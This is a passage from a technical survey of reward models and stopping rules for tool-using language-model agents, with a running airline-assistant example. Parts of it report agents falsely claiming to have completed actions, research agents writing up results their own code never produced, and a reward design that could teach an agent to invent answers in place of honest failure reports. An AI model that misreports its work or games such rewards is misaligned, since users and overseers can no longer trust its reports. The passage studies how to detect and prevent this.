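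Oh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict which runs would succeed on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the airline tasks, progress advantage had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, for three of them. On the retail tasks, the judge was better for three agents, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.68 to 0.72 for progress advantage, and the two were almost equal for the fourth. Progress advantage can be calculated without labels, but a strong judge may still assess some tasks better.

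The derivation assumes that the released model is close to optimal for its training objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have little way to test this, since developers rarely publish full training details. Like any advantage estimate, the ratio also omits whatever the training reward did not measure, such as compliance with airline policy.

Another difficulty is that the public base model is often not the one from which reinforcement learning started. To measure the effect, Oh and colleagues trained their own agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the scores to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Choosing by score found a successful attempt every time when the reference was the true starting model, but beat random selection by only 4.1 points when it was the public base model. Using a reference made by averaging the weights of the base and final models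 recovered about 60% of the lost performance. In FrozenLake, a game where moves succeed only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar improvements, and all fell far short of perfect selection.

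## How a run ends and how the ending is scored

Outcome-based labels require every run to have an outcome. An agent may finish its work, run out of steps, or stop because of a crash. A score of zero is right for some of these endings but misleading for others.

### Ways a run can end

In many systems, the agent ends the run with a special action, such as the finish action in ReAct. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out research projects and end them by committing a final report. Other systems look for a marked answer in the agent's text. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search a large library of tools and call several at once. The agent writes its final answer between two tags.

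BFCL ends a round as soon as the agent produces anything other than a tool call. This rule is easy to apply, but an agent could trigger it by accident. If the airline assistant wrote "I'll check the fare rules next" without making the call, the round would end as if it had given a final answer.

A run can also end without the agent deciding to stop. Yue and colleagues stop ParaAgent after 15 turns during training, and Fei and colleagues give each research agent a fixed budget. Crashes also end runs, but less predictably. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent directed another that browsed the web. The browsing agent kept clicking on the same page without learning anything new. Then a content filter rejected a request from the directing agent, and the run stopped with an error.

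The last entry in the record often doesn't show why the run ended. If it is a tool result, the run may have reached its step or time limit, or the software may have crashed. The software that runs the agent therefore needs to record the reason, and the scorer needs to see it.

### When a cutoff counts as a failure

Suppose the software stops Run A after the third step, just as the fare rule comes back. The airline assistant has neither cancelled the booking nor refused to, so there is no outcome yet. A developer could count the run as a failure and give the third step a learning target of 0, or could estimate how the run would have ended. Six of the eight continuations from this point succeeded, which gives a target of 0.75.

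The choice greatly affects the score of the second rules query. The value before that step was 0.60, so a target of 0.75 gives the query an advantage of +0.15, while a target of 0 gives it −0.60. With a target of 0, a useful query scores almost as badly as the forbidden cancellation, which had an advantage of −0.70.

According to Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, the right choice depends on why the limit exists. Developers often cut runs short during training only to save time or to give the agent more varied experience. The limit is then no part of the task, and the target should include the estimated value of continuing:

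$$y_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r_t+\gamma\,\hat V(h_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise, including at a cutoff.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\hat V$ is the estimated value. Using an estimate in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues used this rule to train a simulated hopping robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

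Other limits are a real part of the task. If the airline's chat window closes after three steps, the customer gets no answer and the run has failed. The target is then $r_t$ at every ending, including the time limit. Before the end, the value must also depend on $k$, the number of steps left before the action:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,\hat V(h_{t+1},\,k-1).$$

The number of steps left can change which action is best. With a three-step limit, the assistant has one step left after its first query times out. A retry would use that step and leave the customer without a reply, so its value is zero. With plenty of steps left, the same retry has a value of 0.66.

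An agent or scorer that isn't given the limit is trained on conflicting targets for what looks like the same situation. If half the runs with Run A's history stop after step 3 and score 0, while the others average 0.75, the model learns a value of 0.375, which is wrong in both cases. In one of Pardo and colleagues' experiments, an agent had three moves to reach a goal on a grid, with a small penalty for each move. Without the time left as input, it always set off for the nearest goal, even when the goal was too far away. An agent that was given the time left stayed where it was when it couldn't reach a goal.

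Knowing the time left can also encourage an agent to take risks. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because falling over no longer reduced its reward. An airline assistant with one step left could similarly learn to guess, because refusing a request without knowing the fare rules might pass the final check, while making another query would certainly fail it.

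If the step limit never changes, an agent can work out how many steps remain by counting its previous ones. ParaAgent's instructions don't mention the 15-turn limit used in training, but its history contains the information the agent would need to learn that limit. A scorer that receives only the last few steps or a running summary can't count all the previous steps, so developers should include the number of remaining steps in its input.

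The table shows how the cause of the ending affects the target. In all four cases, the record ends with the same fare rule.

| What stopped Run A after step 3 | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A limit used only in training | 0.75 | The assistant could have continued |
| A chat window that always closes after three steps | 0 | The customer will get no answer |
| An unrelated server failure | 0.75 | The failure reveals nothing about the assistant's work |
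| A crash caused by the assistant's own action | 0 | The same action could crash the system in real use |

The third row follows Pardo and colleagues, who recommend bootstrapping whenever something other than the task ends a run. The bootstrapped estimate should still reflect what the agent was doing. In the web-browsing run, the content filter caused the final error, but the agent was already stuck, so an accurate estimate of its chances of success would have been low.

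Bootstrapping is riskier for tool-using agents than for Pardo and colleagues' robots. The airline assistant gets no reward until the end, so its target at a cutoff is entirely an estimate, while the hopping robot's target includes rewards measured as it moves.

An agent that stalls until every cutoff shows how this can go wrong. If stalling changes nothing that matters, the value before and after each stalling step must satisfy

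$$V=\gamma V.$$

With $\gamma=1$, any number satisfies this equation, so an estimate of 0.75 could persist even though the agent never succeeds. The only solution is zero when $\gamma<1$. A developer who bootstraps needs either a discount or enough runs that continue to a real ending. Counting every cutoff as a failure avoids the problem but penalizes agents that are slow but otherwise doing well.

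Leaving the cut-off runs out of the training data creates a different bias. Failed searches tended to be longer in Wu and colleagues' study, so removing long runs would remove more failures than successes. A reward model trained on the remaining runs would score long ones too high.

### Faults in the ending

An agent that chooses to stop may do so at the wrong time or give a false account of its work. Bi and colleagues developed AgentScope, a system that looks for ten types of failure in an agent's record. It defines each type as a logical condition and uses a language model to evaluate the parts that require judgement.

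*Premature termination* means that the agent stops before it has met the requirements for finishing. If $H$ is the conversation history and $o_{\text{last}}$ is the last output, the condition is

$$\neg\,\text{goalMet}\big(o_{\text{last}},\,\text{endReq}(H)\big).$$

The function endReq collects the stated requirements, such as an exact answer with an explanation. The airline assistant would meet this condition if it looked up the booking and then told the customer to check the fare rules themselves. But the formula doesn't account for who ended the run, so a run that the software cut off after step 3 would also meet the condition, although the assistant never decided to stop. A scorer should check the recorded reason for the ending before counting it against the agent.

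*Termination miss* is the opposite fault, in which the agent gives its final answer and then carries on. With $N_{\text{output}}$ for the final outputs and $N_{\text{post}}$ for the agent's later steps, the condition is

$$\exists\,n_f\in N_{\text{output}}:\;|N_{\text{post}}|>0\;\wedge\;\text{continued}(n_f,N_{\text{post}}).$$

An agent can keep acting after its final answer if that answer is an ordinary message, but not if the software stops the agent at its finish signal. The extra steps may do damage. Suppose the assistant in Run B correctly refuses the cancellation and offers a change of flight, but then changes the booking before the customer has agreed. A scorer that stopped reading at the answer would miss that the customer is now on the wrong flight.

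A false claim of completion is harder to recognize from the last message. "I have changed your flight" contains everything a customer needs to hear, so it might satisfy goalMet even if the assistant never called the flight-change tool. Bi and colleagues use another condition to check whether the agent asserts earlier facts or tool results that don't appear in the record. Checking the final database, where a system can do so, can also expose the false claim.

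Research agents make false claims of this kind too. Fei and colleagues found reports that gave results the agent's own code did not produce, or described methods the agent never ran. The agents had been told to review their reports before finishing. Fei and colleagues built a judge to find such failures, which can run code and inspect the agent's code, logs and data files. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, it found 80.7% of the failures, compared with 63.5% for a language model that read only the transcript. These figures cover 45 kinds of failure. The judge with file access also followed a stricter procedure, so that access may explain only part of the difference.

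An agent may also never answer at all. One cause is a *step loop*, in which a group of steps repeats the previous group without making progress. For groups of $k$ steps, Bi and colleagues write

$$\exists\,t:\;\text{loopRepeat}\big((n_{t-k},\ldots,n_{t-1}),\,(n_t,\ldots,n_{t+k-1})\big).$$

The test compares results as well as actions. The assistant's second rules query in Run A repeats the first, but it returns the rule, so it makes progress. If the assistant kept sending the query and every attempt timed out, the condition would apply. Checking for loops was the slowest of AgentScope's tests because the number of comparisons grows quickly with the length of the run. It took about 85 seconds per run in a sample of 20.

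An agent can also use up its budget on new searches. The loop condition would miss this, but the software can detect it without a language model because the record contains a budget stop and no finish signal.

Identifying why a run failed is still difficult. Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 runs with deliberately introduced failures. Using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, it identified the correct type of failure in 42–46% of runs, compared with 18–21% when the same models were used as ordinary judges. Those results cover all ten failure types, so accuracy on faults in the ending could be higher or lower.

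### ParaAgent's answer reward

Yue and colleagues attach a specific reward to each kind of ending. A language model judges the final answer on three points:

- *Quality*: does the answer correctly complete everything the user asked for?
- *Faithfulness*: do the tool results support the claims that the answer attributes to them?
- *Utility*: do the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the answer says?

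The judge can reply yes, partly or no, but "partly" counts as no. The three replies determine the reward.

| Do the tool results contain enough evidence? | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Complete and faithful | 1.5 |
| Yes | Faithful but incomplete | 0.5 |
| Yes | Unfaithful | 0 |
| No | Judged complete and faithful | 0.5 |
| No | Any other answer, including an honest report that the tools failed | −0.5 |
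| Either | No final answer | −0.5 |

A run that reaches the 15-turn limit without an answer falls into the last row. Yue and colleagues therefore treat the limit as part of the task, even though they set it for training.

An agent is penalized even if it honestly reports that it failed. Under the judge's instructions, the tasks are meant to be completable, and reporting a failure doesn't complete one. The penalty gives the agent a reason to retry or look for another tool. But the simulated tools return deliberate errors, such as network failures, so an agent can do everything right and still lack the evidence it needs. It then gets −0.5 whether it admits this, invents an answer or stays silent.

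ParaAgent learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task. If all eight get −0.5, the answer reward favours none of them. Suppose the agent admits in seven attempts that the tools failed, but in the eighth invents an answer that the judge mistakes for complete and faithful. The invented answer gets 0.5, about 2.5 standard deviations above the group average, and the seven honest reports fall slightly below the average. Training would then encourage the agent to invent answers. The judge could make this mistake, since its ratings matched people's on 89% of quality ratings and 83% of faithfulness ratings in a test on 100 runs.

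The answer reward $R_{\text{ans}}$ is one part of the reward for the whole run. For tasks with a known set of required tools,

$$R=0.1\,f_{\text{found}}+0.4\,f_{\text{called}}+R_{\text{ans}},$$

where $f_{\text{found}}$ is the share of those tools that the agent found and $f_{\text{called}}$ is the share that it called successfully. A perfect run scores 2.0. An agent that calls every required tool successfully but never answers scores 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. If the agent finds every tool, all its calls fail and it says so, it scores only 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, because failed calls don't count. The honest agent gets the lower score even though it at least told the user what happened.

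If the fare-rules system were down all day, the airline assistant's best reply would be to say that it can't confirm whether the customer may cancel. Rewarding such reports more generously might teach agents to give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. A developer could limit that risk by giving 0 instead of −0.5 only when the record shows that the tools failed and the agent made a reasonable effort to find another way.

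The ending also affects the credit that ParaAgent gets for earlier work. Yue and colleagues reward it for planning its tool calls in a sensible order, but they multiply this reward by $R_{\text{ans}}$, limited to between 0 and 1, so a run without an answer gets no planning reward. When they removed this rule, success fell from 49.7% to 40.6% on ToolBench, a large set of tool-use tasks, and from 24% to 20% on a set of 50 tasks. They explain that a plan can be consistent and still leave out tools that the task requires.

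### When quitting early looks good

Scores for individual steps can favour agents that give up. The smallest agent in Fan and colleagues' AgentProcessBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

The labelling rules strengthen this effect because steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong. In Run A, two of the five steps are correct, or 40%. If the assistant had looked up the booking and then told the customer it couldn't help, one of its two steps would be correct, or 50%. Cutting Run A off after step 3 raises the share to 67%, with no wrong steps, although none of these three runs helps the customer.

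Fan and colleagues present first-error accuracy as a fairer measure, since every run counts once regardless of its length. The measure helps when comparing judges, but it doesn't measure how well an agent works. Comparing agents still requires their success rates alongside their step scores.

The rule for ending a run also affects how long failed runs last. The table includes HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require several pieces of information.

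| Dataset | Steps in failed runs | Steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 2.7 | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 7.8 | 4.0 | 27.1% |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 | 12.6 | 47.3% |
| BFCL | 9.6 | 11.5 | 64.3% |

*Step counts are averages per run.*

Failed runs are longer than successful ones in every dataset except BFCL. Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to BFCL's rule that any action other than a tool call ends the round. In the other datasets, a struggling agent tends to keep exploring. The BFCL rule may also help explain why its failed runs contain so many correct steps, since mistakes have less time to compound when a run ends early. However, the tasks also differ in other ways.

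A reward model could rely on these patterns instead of judging the work. A model trained on GAIA might learn that long runs usually fail, and would then give low scores to many of the successful runs in BFCL.

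## Deciding when a run should stop

When a run should stop depends on what another step could still achieve, and the number of steps taken is a poor guide to this. The agent usually decides when to stop, but the surrounding software can also check its request to finish, or stop the run when the reward model's scores suggest it will fail.

### What another step is worth

Let $F(h_t)$ be the chance of success if the agent finishes now, and let $c$ be the cost of a step, measured on the same scale. The best the agent can achieve from history $h_t$ is

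$$W(h_t)=\max\Big\{F(h_t),\;\mathbb E[W(h_{t+1})]-c\Big\},$$

where the expectation is over the possible results of the best next action. The agent should continue only if the second term is larger. $W$ appears on both sides because the agent faces the same choice again after the next step.

If steps were unlimited and took no time or compute, and results never misled the agent, it would rarely have a reason to stop, because it could always look at one more result and then finish as it would have anyway. A reward model that predicts only final success therefore gives an agent little reason to save steps.

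Suppose the airline assistant's first rules query has timed out. If it refuses the cancellation without knowing the rule, it will pass the final check half the time, so guessing has a value of 0.5. Querying again has a value of 0.66, because the query will probably return the rule, and the assistant then succeeds 70% of the time. The second query is therefore worth making if the penalty for it is less than 0.16.

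Repeated failures change the calculation if they are evidence of an outage. Suppose that, before the first call, there was a 10% chance that the fare-rules system would be down all day, and that a working system times out on 20% of calls.

| Timeouts so far | Chance of an outage | Chance that the next query works | Gain from one more query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% | 0.144 |
| 1 | 36% | 51% | 0.103 |
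| 2 | 74% | 21% | 0.042 |
| 3 | 93% | 5% | 0.011 |

If a query carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant should try again after one timeout and stop after two in a row, regardless of how many steps it has taken.

### Agents that don't act on their own judgements

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop for this reason. They gave seven agents HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs to search, two of which contained the necessary facts. An agent had eight actions in total and could use each one to search, look up a keyword or finish.

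To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. Each task had versions in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one to three bad results, or failed from the third result on. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss the recoveries, and one that never gave up would waste its whole budget on a broken tool.

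After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful, so the question couldn't affect the real run. Every model whose judgements they recorded called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. Most of the models called a necessary paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

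The agents rarely acted on these judgements. In runs where the tool failed throughout and the agent had judged five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B went on to answer 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. In the other runs, the agents kept searching until the budget ran out.

The models would have done better to answer after five useless results than to continue. When the software forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, the model got 114 of 284 questions right. When left alone, it answered only one of them. The three smallest models succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time when they continued. The correct answers had to come from the models' memory, which works for questions based on Wikipedia but wouldn't help with a particular customer's fare rules.

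The agents might have continued because they expected the next search to work. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances as better if it answered immediately at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. Mistaken optimism can't explain why the agents continued at the remaining points, although self-reported probabilities are a rough measure of what a model expects.

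### What makes an agent stop

An agent can stop at a sensible time for the wrong reason. One that always answers at its sixth action will seem to respond to repeated failures, because failures accumulate as time passes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing histories of the same length. Their time-matched contrast is

$$\Delta=\sum_t w_t\Big[\Pr(\text{answer}\mid t,\text{ all results useless})-\Pr(\text{answer}\mid t,\text{ an earlier result useful})\Big].$$

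In both groups, the agent has judged the latest result useless. The weights $w_t$ add up to one and are larger for steps with plenty of data in both groups. The sum covers decisions after three to six results and leaves out the final action, which is the agent's last chance to answer.

A positive Δ means that a longer run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop. An agent that stops based only on elapsed time or a deadline has a Δ of zero. For example, suppose one agent judged all four of its results useless, while another found only its second result useful. If agents answer in 30% of cases like the first and 10% of cases like the second, that step contributes a difference of +0.20.

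A negative Δ is harder to interpret, because an agent that has already found something useful may reasonably decide to answer. The researchers therefore fitted a second model that separates the effect of earlier useful evidence from that of the current streak of useless results. Each further result judged useless lowered the smaller models' probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

They then tried giving the agents more information or instructions. Each cell below shows the average success rate over the six versions of the task, followed by Δ.

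| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2 / −0.11 | 26.3 / −0.02 | 44.8 / −0.06 | 50.9 / −0.07 |
| May answer from memory | 21.3 / −0.16 | 26.9 / −0.19 | 42.3 / −0.32 | 51.7 / +0.01 |
| Budget stated, with a countdown | 32.8 / −0.18 | 31.2 / −0.10 | 46.4 / −0.20 | 58.1 / 0.00 |
| Budget and a price per call | 32.6 / −0.18 | 31.7 / −0.17 | 45.8 / −0.19 | 57.5 / +0.09 |
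| Stopping rule in the prompt | 20.6 / −0.31 | 26.7 / +0.09 | 43.9 / −0.18 | 52.6 / +0.08 |
| Stopping rule enforced by software | 23.7 / +0.33 | 32.8 / +0.37 | 47.4 / +0.33 | 57.2 / +0.33 |
| Enforced rule and stated budget | 37.5 / +0.21 | 33.7 / +0.27 | 47.8 / +0.20 | 57.8 / +0.19 |

*Success in percent / Δ.*

The prompts changed when the agents stopped, but mostly not what they responded to. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it often stopped too early. On 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result. When the prompt stated a budget, the three smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers to failing-tool questions at the last allowed action.

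The stopping rule told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. When the rule was in the prompt, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Writing the agent's running count of useless results into the conversation didn't help either, and Δ stayed between −0.24 and −0.14 for the three smaller models.

In the enforced version, once an agent has judged five results in a row useless, the software removes every action except finishing. This almost guarantees a positive Δ, so success rate is the better test. It rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. But part of that gain came from making the agents answer. When the software applied the same rule to random judgements, the three smaller models' success rates were only 1.1 to 2.9 points lower than with their own judgements.

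The table also shows that stating the budget in the prompt worked about as well as the enforced rule for three models and beat it by 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. That model's main problem was answering too early, which the budget prompt discouraged. If calls are free and the deadline is known, waiting until the end does little harm.

When the limit was 16 actions instead of 8, the smaller models with a stated budget typically answered at action 16. They made roughly twice as many calls to the failing tool but did not succeed more often. Under the enforced rule, however, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still answered at action 6.

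Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. At the same step, it answered an estimated 12 percentage points more often when the tool had failed from the start than when it had failed from the third result, based on 100 questions. Even so, it used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule intervened in a separate run. The rule raised its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all six versions of the task wasn't statistically significant.

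Extra reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. With reasoning, it answered 97% of failing-tool questions from memory, compared with 11% without. When the tool was about to recover after two failures, it answered before seeing a real result 47% of the time. Search-R1, an agent trained to search with reinforcement learning, was also no more likely to stop after longer failures.

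Zhang and colleagues defined Δ after seeing some of their results, which could have biased their conclusions, so they repeated the main tests on 300 new questions and got the same pattern. But the failures in these tests were unusually easy to spot. A simple program that counted the words shared by the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' own judgements. When the results were irrelevant paragraphs on the right topic, the four open models judged 84–97% of them useless and answered after five such judgements in 2–23% of cases.

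The limit of five also suits tools that recover quickly. When the tool recovered after five failures, the enforced rule stopped the run just too soon and lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21.3 points. Developers would need to choose the limit for each tool. They could take the usefulness judgements from a step-level reward model, or from the agent's own reasoning, which avoids an extra call at each step.

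### Checking a request to finish

An agent can also stop before it has the evidence for its answer. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent has to support its request to finish. A program compares three records:

- The *contract* lists what the answer must contain, which entities and dates it must cover, and which calculations the agent may use. The agent can't write or change it during the run.
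- The *ledger* holds a receipt for every tool call, including what the agent asked, what came back and whether the call succeeded.
- The *certificate* is the agent's own list of claims, with the receipts and calculation behind each one.

Suppose the airline's contract requires the time since booking and the length of the cancellation window. In Run B, the assistant could submit this certificate with its refusal:

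| Required item | Value | Receipt | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since booking | 72 hours | Booking lookup | Difference between two times |
| Cancellation window | 24 hours | Second rules query | None; copied from the result |

The program first checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that it includes every required item. For each claim, it then checks that the receipts exist and that the calls succeeded and concern the right booking. Finally, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the claimed value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue and receives a code that identifies the problem. The agent couldn't cite the first rules query, which timed out, or falsely claim to have changed a flight when the contract requires a receipt for the change.

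Liu first tested the method on 36 artificial tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Each task had one correct version and eight versions with a deliberate fault, such as a missing item or a receipt for the wrong entity. The method accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The main comparison, an existing check on finish requests, accepted 252 of the faulty versions. A language model that read the whole record accepted 56 faulty versions, but it also did not accept 18 of the 36 correct ones.

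Most of the faults break requirements that the program explicitly checks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Removing the check for missing items let through all 36 cases with an omission, and removing the repeated calculation let through all 36 with an altered value. The test shows that the checks work as intended, but it can't measure how often real agents make mistakes that the checks don't cover.

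A second experiment let agents respond to a rejection. They started from either a complete or an incomplete record and could make up to three more tool calls. The table covers 22 tasks, with three attempts from each starting point.

| Check on the finish request | Stopped too early, of 66 incomplete starts | Finished with support, of all 132 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing check | 47 | 84 |
| Existing check with its recovery procedure | 40 | 92 |
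| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 |

Evidence-carrying termination prevented every unsupported stop without reducing the number of supported answers. It didn't ensure that agents would find the missing evidence, and 35 of the 132 runs still ended without a supported answer. It used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than the existing check and its recovery procedure.

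The guarantee also depends on the contract and ledger. If the software that writes the ledger records a false result, the program will accept claims based on it. It also won't check any requirement the contract leaves out. In Run A, the assistant could support its announcement of a refund with a genuine receipt for the cancellation, so the contract would also have to require that the fare rules allowed it. Even then, the booking would already be gone by the time the assistant asked to finish.

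The method also doesn't determine when an agent should give up. During an all-day outage, the assistant could never get a successful receipt for the fare rules, so the program would keep signaling it to continue. Liu leaves it to a separate rule to decide when an agent is stuck.

### Watching the reward model's scores

A reward model can help to stop a failing run before the agent asks to finish. The simplest method is to stop as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold, but this produces more false alarms the more often the software checks. Suppose a successful run has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold at any one step. If those chances were independent, the software would wrongly stop

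$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

of successful ten-step runs. Scores within a run are usually related, so the real figure may be lower, but extra checks can never reduce it.

Stopping every run that scores below a threshold can discard many successful runs, even when the scores are accurate probabilities of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and the rest score 0.5, and both scores match the true success rates. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would stop about half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so much larger.

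Their method, e-valuator, treats the decision as a statistical test that continues throughout the run. It starts from the assumption that the run will succeed and looks for evidence against it. If $S_1,\ldots,S_t$ are the reward model's scores so far, the evidence is

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\ldots,S_t)},$$

where $p_0$ describes the scores of runs that fail and $p_1$ those of runs that succeed. A high $M_t$ therefore points to failure.

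Each new score multiplies the evidence by how much likelier that score is in failed runs than in successful ones, given the earlier scores. Suppose an airline run produces these ratios:

| Step | Ratio for the new score | Running product, $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

To stop at most 5% of successful runs, the software sets the threshold at 1/0.05 = 20. It stops this run after the fourth step, even though no single score was strong evidence of failure.

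The threshold works because, in successful runs, each new ratio averages 1 whatever the earlier scores were:

$$\sum_s p_1(s\mid\text{past})\,\frac{p_0(s\mid\text{past})}{p_1(s\mid\text{past})}=\sum_s p_0(s\mid\text{past})=1.$$

The running product therefore also averages 1. If more than 5% of successful runs reached 20 and stopped there, those runs alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. So at most 5% of successful runs reach 20, no matter how many times the software checks. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

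The 5% limit applies to the share of successful runs that the software stops, so more than 5% of the stopped runs could have succeeded. If only 10% of all runs fail, the initial odds of failure are 1 to 9. An $M_t$ of 22.5 raises them to 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance of failure.

In practice, nobody knows the exact ratios. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from past runs by training a simple classifier at each step to predict success from the scores so far. If $\hat g_t$ is its prediction and $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, the estimate is

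$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

When the ratios are estimated, a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. E-valuator therefore chooses the threshold from a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest $\hat M_t$ in each run and sets a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for the small sample. Having 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer, E-valuator never stops a run.

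The researchers tested the method on six datasets with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. In one comparison on HotpotQA, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%, far higher than most developers would accept.

| Method | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratios with a Ville-type threshold | 41% | 84% |
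| Raw scores with a threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit, and e-valuator caught more than twice as many failed runs. It therefore gained from both the running evidence and the threshold based on past runs.

Stopping runs early can also reduce accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the cost of tokens and on whether the agent can use the saved tokens to start a new attempt.

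The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold, which may no longer be true after a new kind of task is introduced or the agent is trained further. The 5% limit is also an average over all successful runs, so the software could stop many successful runs on an unusual task and still stay below it. The decision to continue should also take into account the resources another step would use and what it could add, as well as the predicted chance of success. Another step may be worthwhile in a run with a 20% chance of success if it uses few resources, and may be unnecessary in a promising run that already has all the evidence it needs.

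### Rewarding a stop when the evidence is sufficient

Training could teach an agent to recognize when it has enough evidence. In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches long conversations and documents for the facts needed to answer a question. At each decision, it either searches or stops. After a search, it saves useful facts as notes or skips the results. Once it stops, another model answers the question from the notes alone.

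A reward model scores every action from 1 to 100. It scores stopping highly if the agent's notes contain enough evidence to answer the question. It judges this using the whole run, the correct answer and the passages that support that answer. The agent doesn't see the correct answer or the list of supporting passages.

A run can contain many searches but only one stop, so a simple average would give the stop little influence. Wang and colleagues first average the scores for each type of action and then average across the types:

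$$R(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A(\tau)|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal A(\tau)}\bar r_c(\tau).$$

Here $\mathcal A(\tau)$ is the set of action types in the run, and $\bar r_c$ is the average score for type $c$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a run has four searches and four saved notes that all score 0.8, followed by a premature stop that scores 0.2. A simple average gives 0.73, and the average by type gives 0.60. Both would give 0.80 if the stop had also scored 0.8, so in this example averaging by type triples the penalty for stopping too soon, from about 0.07 to 0.20.

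The formula has a loophole because it counts only the types of action that occur. If the agent in this example reached its limit of eight steps without stopping, its reward would be 0.80, higher than if it had stopped with a score of 0.7. The instructions tell the agent to stop at its final decision, which should prevent most such cases. The reward also has no direct penalty for extra searches, although poor or repetitive ones can lower the average search score.

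On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the trained agent had an overall F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 61.0, compared with 55.8 for the base model. The average score for stopping also rose during training. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the system without the stop score or with a simple average, so the stop score's contribution is unknown. Training applies the reward for the whole run to every action in it, so a premature stop can still be rewarded for good searches earlier in the run.

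This reward teaches an agent to stop once it has found the evidence, which is only one good reason to stop. If the search tool were permanently broken, the notes would never be sufficient, and the agent would get a low score for stopping no matter how long it had searched. Rewarding it for giving up at the right time would require a separate estimate of whether another search was likely to help.

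## Combining step scores into one judgement

A process reward model scores each step of a run, but a developer choosing one run out of eight needs a single score for each run. An aggregation method combines the step scores into one. The choice of method can affect whether the developer picks a run that breaks the fare rules, even when the step scores are the same.

### Seven rules on three runs

Suppose a reward model scores the five steps of Run A 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The 0.1 is for the forbidden cancellation. The 0.8 is for the refund announcement, which the model judged in isolation as a clear and polite message. Run B scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. Its first three steps are the same as Run A's, but their scores differ slightly because a language model can give the same text different scores each time.

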